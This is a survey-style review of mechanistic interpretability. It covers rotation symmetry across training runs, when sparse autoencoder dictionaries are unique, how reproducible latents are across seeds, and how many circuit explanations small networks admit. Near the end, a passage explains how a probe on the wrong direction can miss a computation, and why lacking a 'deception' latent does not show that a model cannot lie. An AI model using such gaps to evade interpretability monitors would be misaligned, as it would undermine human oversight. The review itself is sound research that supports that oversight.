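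A direct check would be to train each SAE from its own random start and compare the decoders before and after applying the fitted rotation. If the models share features and differ by a random rotation, the cosines should be near chance before the rotation and much higher afterward.

### Whether the rotation is really random

McCann describes fitting and testing each rotation on the same batch of activations, and mentions no separate test text. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 independent angles, so some overfitting is possible. If McCann used all 65,536 tokens, the batch would contain about 33.6 million numbers, which is probably enough to keep overfitting small. Directions in which the activations hardly vary matter more for the claim that the rotation is random, because the fit there depends mostly on noise and that part of the rotation would look random in any case. McCann notes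 that the activations before the first block vary in very few directions.

Two of the tests for randomness can't even distinguish a random rotation from a reordering of the coordinates. The first measures the distance between the fitted rotation R and the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged:

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2·trace(R))

where d is the number of dimensions and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. McCann found an average of 31.99, very close to the 32.00 expected for a random rotation. But a reordering that moves every coordinate has a trace of zero, so its distance is exactly 32.

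The second test uses R's eigenvalues, which give the angles by which R rotates different planes. McCann could not distinguish them from those of random rotations. A reordering that moves all 512 coordinates around in one long cycle has evenly spaced eigenvalues, so it would pass this test as well.

A third measurement does rule out a simple reordering. McCann searched for the permutation closest to each fitted rotation. The average distance was 29.6, compared with 0 if the models had differed only in the order of their coordinates and nearly 30 for a random rotation. The models don't seem to share individual axes, at least for most of the residual stream.

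This may seem to conflict with Adam's tendency to produce very large values on a few coordinates. If a model has a value of 20 on one of 512 coordinates, a uniformly random rotation spreads it out to about 0.9 on each. Two models that both have such outliers therefore can't differ by a uniformly random rotation, because the rotation must map one model's outliers onto the other's.

The two findings are compatible if only a few directions follow this rule. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change how Adam works, so chance should decide which coordinates become outliers in each run. The map between two models could then send one model's few outlier coordinates to the other's and rotate the rest almost randomly. In 512 dimensions, a few such pairs would hardly change McCann's statistics. McCann doesn't report the activations' kurtosis or where the fitted rotations send the largest coordinates,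 and both would be easy to check.

### What a rotation leaves unexplained

McCann's stronger claim, that the models compute the same function up to a rotation, goes beyond the measurements. In the bracket models, McCann aligned four models with a fifth by rotating their residual streams and reordering their heads and neurons. McCann then used the fifth to predict how much damage removing each component would do. The models gave nearly the same answers but depended on their components differently, since the correlation between predicted and actual damage was only 0.52 to 0.69.

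The steering experiments are also incomplete. McCann calculated vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one Pythia model and added them to the other models without rotating them. The vectors changed the other models' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the experiment measured only the size of the change, and a vector in an arbitrary direction could change a model's output a lot without reversing its sentiment. Showing that a rotation makes the vectors work in another model would require rotating them first and checking that they have the intended effect, and the paper reports no such result.

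Comparing checkpoints from one training run gives some idea of when a model settles on its coordinates. McCann compared the middle layer of the same Pythia model at steps 3,000 and 143,000. The fitted rotation was 16.8 from the identity, about half the distance between separate runs, and the average cosine between each axis and its rotated version was 0.72. The coordinates had therefore shifted considerably since step 3,000 but were still much closer to their earlier positions than to those of another run. This result covers only one layer of one model, but it fits Brown and colleagues' finding that networks agree more on their axes when they share their first few blocks.

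## Whether sparsity picks out unique directions

Even if separately trained networks use different axes, each network's activations may have a natural set of directions. Statistical methods for finding these directions rely on an assumption about the concepts behind the activations, such as that they vary independently or that only a few are active at once. Whether there is a unique set of directions to find depends on that assumption.

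### Why Gaussian sources leave the axes free

Suppose each activation vector x is a mixture of hidden quantities s, called sources, such as the strengths of "plural" and "past tense":

x = As

Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one source. We observe many vectors x and want to recover A.

If the sources are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), x is also Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance AAᵀ. The mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution. Replacing A with AQ, for any rotation Q, leaves the covariance unchanged, because AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. Both matrices therefore give x the same distribution, and we can't determine which has the right columns however many activation vectors we collect. In two dimensions with A = I, the data form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

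### How independent component analysis fixes the rotation

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. Suppose two sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the data lie on the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns these points into (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but one is zero exactly when the other is not, so they aren't independent and the rotated axes are ruled out.

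ICA usually begins by rescaling the data to have a variance of 1 in every direction, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian, because a mixture of independent sources is closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves. Kurtosis can measure this if we calculate it for one coordinate over many inputs, rather than over the entries of one vector. For example, a source that is 0 for 90% of inputs and otherwise 3.16 or −3.16 with equal probability has a kurtosis of 10. An equal mixture of two such sources has a kurtosis of 6.5, which is closer to the Gaussian value of 3.

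Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if A is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, the solution is unique apart from the order, sign and scale of the sources. The scale is undetermined because doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves the product As unchanged.

This guarantee depends on the mixing being linear. If x = f(s) and f can be any nonlinear function, infinitely many sets of independent sources can produce the same data, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999. For example, one can stretch each source until it follows the same Gaussian distribution, then rotate the stretched sources. Rotation keeps such sources independent, so the result is a new set of independent sources. Uniqueness requires further assumptions, for example that the sources' distributions change over time in a known way.

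### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Basic ICA finds no more sources than x has coordinates, so it can't handle superposition. Sparse dictionary learning allows a longer list of directions, called a dictionary, but assumes that each activation vector combines at most k of them. A vector's code lists the strength of each direction in that vector.

A unique answer requires the spark condition, which means that two different codes with at most k active entries never produce the same vector. Equivalently, in any set of 2k directions, none is a combination of the others. Three different directions in a plane meet this condition for k = 1, because their lines cross only at the origin. They don't meet it for k = 2, because any two of them can produce every point in the plane.

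Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved that under the spark condition, sufficiently varied data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its directions. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar theorem for SAEs. For some set of k·C(d, k)² examples, only one dictionary that satisfies the spark condition can rebuild every example exactly with k active entries. Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from a dictionary of d.

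For d = 16 and k = 3, that is 940,800 examples. For an SAE with 16,384 directions and 64 active entries, the number has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem offers little assurance for language models. It also assumes exact reconstruction, which SAEs trained on language models don't achieve.

### What an SAE minimises

In symbols, an SAE's code f and rebuilt vector x̂ are

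f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the learned directions. Each entry of f, together with its direction, is called a latent. In the standard version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_d|)

The sum in brackets is the code's L1 norm, and λ sets its weight. Training usually fixes the length of every direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to compensate.

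Rotating a code preserves its length but can change its L1 norm. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the L1 norm from 1 to about 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours directions that can rebuild typical activations with few active latents. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but they set all except the k largest entries of the code to zero. This also favours certain axes, because a rotation usually turns one active entry into several.

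These preferred axes belong to the code, not the residual stream. If we rotate the stream and adjust W_enc and W_dec to match, the codes and the loss stay the same. An SAE could therefore have a unique set of directions even though the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary.

### The best directions for the SAE may not be the network's

Even if the SAE's objective has a unique solution, that solution might not consist of the directions that the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

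Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, so their sum has length 1.41. Representing that sum with two separate latents gives an L1 norm of 2, while a single latent pointing between them gives 1.41. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so the single "blue square" latent has the lower loss, even if one later layer uses only the colour and another only the shape.

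Showing that the network uses a direction still requires causal experiments. The rotation test in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* is a step toward showing this.

### Training the same SAE from different seeds

If an SAE's objective has only one good solution and training finds it, SAEs that start from different random weights should learn the same directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160m. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed.

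They paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. In a larger SAE, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and with about 131,000 latents, 30% were.

Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP with different random seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents or allowing more of them to be active at once reduced it.

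Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 and a different description. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable patterns. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop.

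They also warn that matches between SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, may partly reflect shared starting weights, because its developers told them that every SAE in it started from the same seed. McCann's decoder comparisons raise the same concern.

### Whether unstable latents share a subspace

A latent may fail to reappear in a second SAE because that SAE didn't capture its information or because it represented the same information along different axes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these cases by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7.

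On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones for reconstruction and for predicting the next token, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them because they were active less often. Their descriptions also mentioned word fragments more often.

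Gerasimov and colleagues report that the unstable latents lie in a lower-dimensional region that is similar from run to run. The unstable latents' effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, was 59% to 65% of the maximum, compared with about 80% for stable latents. However, the unstable group was about a fifth the size of the stable group, and smaller groups tend to have a lower effective rank. The region also spans roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable.

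Another test gives better evidence of a shared region. The researchers trained a classifier on one SAE to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions, then applied it to other SAEs. It worked almost as well on those, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.7, whereas labelling every latent unstable would score below 0.2.

They also built artificial data to show how this kind of instability can arise. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 true features, with eight active at a time. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about 25% of runs.

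The spark condition explains this. With eight active features, it requires that no feature in any set of 16 be a combination of the others. The 20 directions in the plane violate it because any third direction in a plane is a combination of two others, so different codes can produce the same vector. The data can therefore determine the plane without determining the directions in it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

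With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and few of the resulting latents were stable. Some latents in these SAEs still received high interpretability scores, so a convincing description of a latent can't replace a check across seeds.

### Conflicting results on which SAEs are consistent

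Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They measure consistency by pairing the directions of two dictionaries one to one and averaging the absolute cosines of the pairs. TopK SAEs trained on language model activations scored about 0.80. They conclude from this that the right design can make SAEs consistent, and they propose consistency as a standard test.

The average cosine can be 0.80 even when many latents are unmatched. If 60% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have 0.575, the average is 0.80, but 40% of the latents fall below the 0.7 threshold. Paulo and Belrose would probably still call a dictionary with those values unstable.

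Studies also disagree about which SAE design works best. Song and colleagues created artificial data with eight dimensions and 16 true features, three of them active at a time. The TopK SAE recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE. On real activations, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the standard SAE did better than the TopK SAE.

| SAE on GPT-2 activations | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
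|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK.

The artificial test may have disadvantaged the standard SAE. The true features took Gaussian values, so they were negative half the time, but a ReLU code can't be negative. Representing both signs would normally take two latents per feature, and the SAE had only one. Its score of 0.63 is also barely above chance, since matching two random dictionaries of this size would give roughly 0.6. The test shows that a TopK SAE can recover the right dictionary under favourable conditions, but is weak evidence that TopK is more consistent for language models.

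The real-data comparison is also complicated, because the standard SAE was more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues got around this trade-off by pooling latents from several SAEs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training briefly from that starting point. The resulting SAE had nearly the usual explained variance, and most of its latents were stable. However, the method requires training several SAEs first, and a latent that reappears reliably could still represent a combination like "blue square".

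### More data and the same features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which an SAE trained on part of the data should approach the one trained on all of it. Both SAEs must have the same objective, their average losses must approach the same limit as the data grow, and training must come close to the best solution. All the best solutions must also contain the same features, apart from their order. The theorem assumes this last condition, so it does not show that the features SAEs learn are unique.

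They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Their standard for a shared latent was nearly the same as Paulo and Belrose's.

| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE, same partner in both pairings | 66.6% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
| BatchTopK SAE, shared latents | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU SAE, same partner in both pairings | 76.2% | 83.1% | 85.3% |
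| ReLU SAE, shared latents | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

SAEs trained on fewer tokens reconstructed about as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but most individual latents still differed. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found a unique set of features.

Shared starting weights may have inflated the figures in the first and third rows. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched ReLU latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 latents, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent weights. One of these two pairs had a cosine below 0.2, so its latents had little in common beyond their index.

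The effect of the amount of data is also hard to separate from the effect of training length. The paper describes using each activation once and keeping the number of training steps fixed. These can't both be true if the batch size stayed the same, so the SAEs trained on less data may also have been trained for fewer steps.

### Whether a larger dictionary finds the basic units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between eight SAEs, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.

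"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports an experiment in which latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) were added to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the added latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the overlapping latents were removed from it to avoid counting the information twice. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Larger SAEs therefore contained new information as well as finer versions of existing latents.

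"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether an SAE's latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the second SAE's latents resembled latents from smaller SAEs.

The completeness result is convincing for the smaller dictionaries, because the added latents improved the reconstruction. The "Einstein" result is harder to interpret, because the second SAE is also trained to be sparse, and the network doesn't necessarily compute a direction as a sum just because it can be written as one. A later layer might respond to Einstein but not to other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues don't rule out canonical units, but they doubt that training larger SAEs will find them, and they recommend choosing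 the size that suits the task.

### Choosing directions by their effect on the vocabulary

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, which looks for sparsity in the output vocabulary instead of in the code. ROTATE splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions without running the model on any text.

1. Apply a reflection to w to get a new vector v of the same length.
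2. Multiply v by the unembedding matrix U to get a score for each token.
3. Adjust the reflection to raise the kurtosis of these scores while keeping v close to w.
4. Store v as a "vocabulary channel", hide the tokens with the most extreme scores, and repeat.

The quantity that step 3 minimises is

loss = −λ log(1 + excess kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(v, w)

A high kurtosis means v strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues chose this measure because neurons that earlier research had linked to a single concept usually have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

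The method resembles ICA but measures kurtosis over tokens rather than inputs. Like an SAE's directions, the channels don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, because v and U rotate together.

Avrahamy and colleagues ran ROTATE with four seeds on 50 neurons in Gemma-2-2B. Channels matched across seeds had an average cosine of 0.9, and their sets of most-affected tokens had an overlap of 0.8 (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set). This is better agreement than SAEs usually reach, but ROTATE's problem is more constrained, since U is fixed and each search has to stay near one known vector.

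The channels still depend on settings the researchers choose. At the best settings found for λ = 0.1, the channels rebuilt 86% of a neuron's weight vector but overlapped considerably. At the best settings for λ = 0.5, they were more distinct but rebuilt only 63%. ROTATE therefore gives fairly reproducible directions for a chosen setting, but the network doesn't determine which setting is right.

To test whether channels describe what neurons do, the researchers had a language model write texts that matched a channel's description and texts that didn't. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the matching texts activated the neuron more strongly than the others for 71% of the channels. The better of two methods based on SAE latents reached 49%, and the random baseline was 25%.

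Removing a channel from a neuron's weights almost eliminated the neuron's response to the inputs assigned to that channel, and barely changed its response to other inputs. Part of this difference is expected because the researchers assigned each input to the channel it aligned with most, so removing that channel would usually change the response more than removing another. Comparing these channels with other ways of dividing the same weight vector would show how much the result depends on these particular channels. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE misses functions unrelated to the vocabulary, such as tracking a token's position.

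### Counting explanations in small networks

Whole explanations, like directions, can be non-unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took networks small enough to search and looked for every explanation that meets common interpretability standards. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

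The researchers first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answer when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They counted 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. An overview diagram in the paper shows only 25 "unique abstractions", so the count seems to depend heavily on which explanations one treats as different.

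Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to groups of neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, the measure used with DAS, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

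These counts probably overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two locations for the same algorithm as incompatible explanations, but a network with spare neurons may run the algorithm in both places. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily pass. An explanation of a language model has to pass many more tests, but there are also many more possible circuits. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The experiments show that perfect scores on these tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, but not how many serious alternatives exist for a language model.

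### When prediction and control are enough

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues consider this view and cite the dispute over DAS, in which Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on the grounds that it still predicts and controls behaviour. If two steering vectors make a model's writing more formal equally well and have the same side effects, they are equally good for that purpose. The same is true of two SAEs used to detect spam if they are equally accurate on the messages they will be used on.

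The reply fails if explanations that match on the tests make different predictions in the situations that matter. In the two-coordinate example from the start, singular sentences give (0, 0), plural ones give (2, 0), and later layers read along (0.6, 0.8). A monitor that reads only the first coordinate detects every plural in these sentences, as does one that reads along (0.6, 0.8). But if an unusual sentence gives (0, 1.5), the later layers still get a reading of 1.2 and produce a plural verb, while the first-coordinate monitor reads 0, as it would for a singular sentence.

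It also fails for permanent removal, because deleting the one circuit that an explanation names may leave another that produces the same behaviour.

A useful description is also not enough to show that a model lacks a feature. Paulo and Belrose mention researchers who hope to list all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie. If about a third of an SAE's latents appear in none of eight other SAEs, the lack of a "deception" latent in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

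Researchers need reproducible units to build on one another's descriptions. A label for latent 1,507 is little use to someone whose SAE has no matching latent, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the amount of training data to suit the purpose and checking reproducibility whenever researchers study individual latents.
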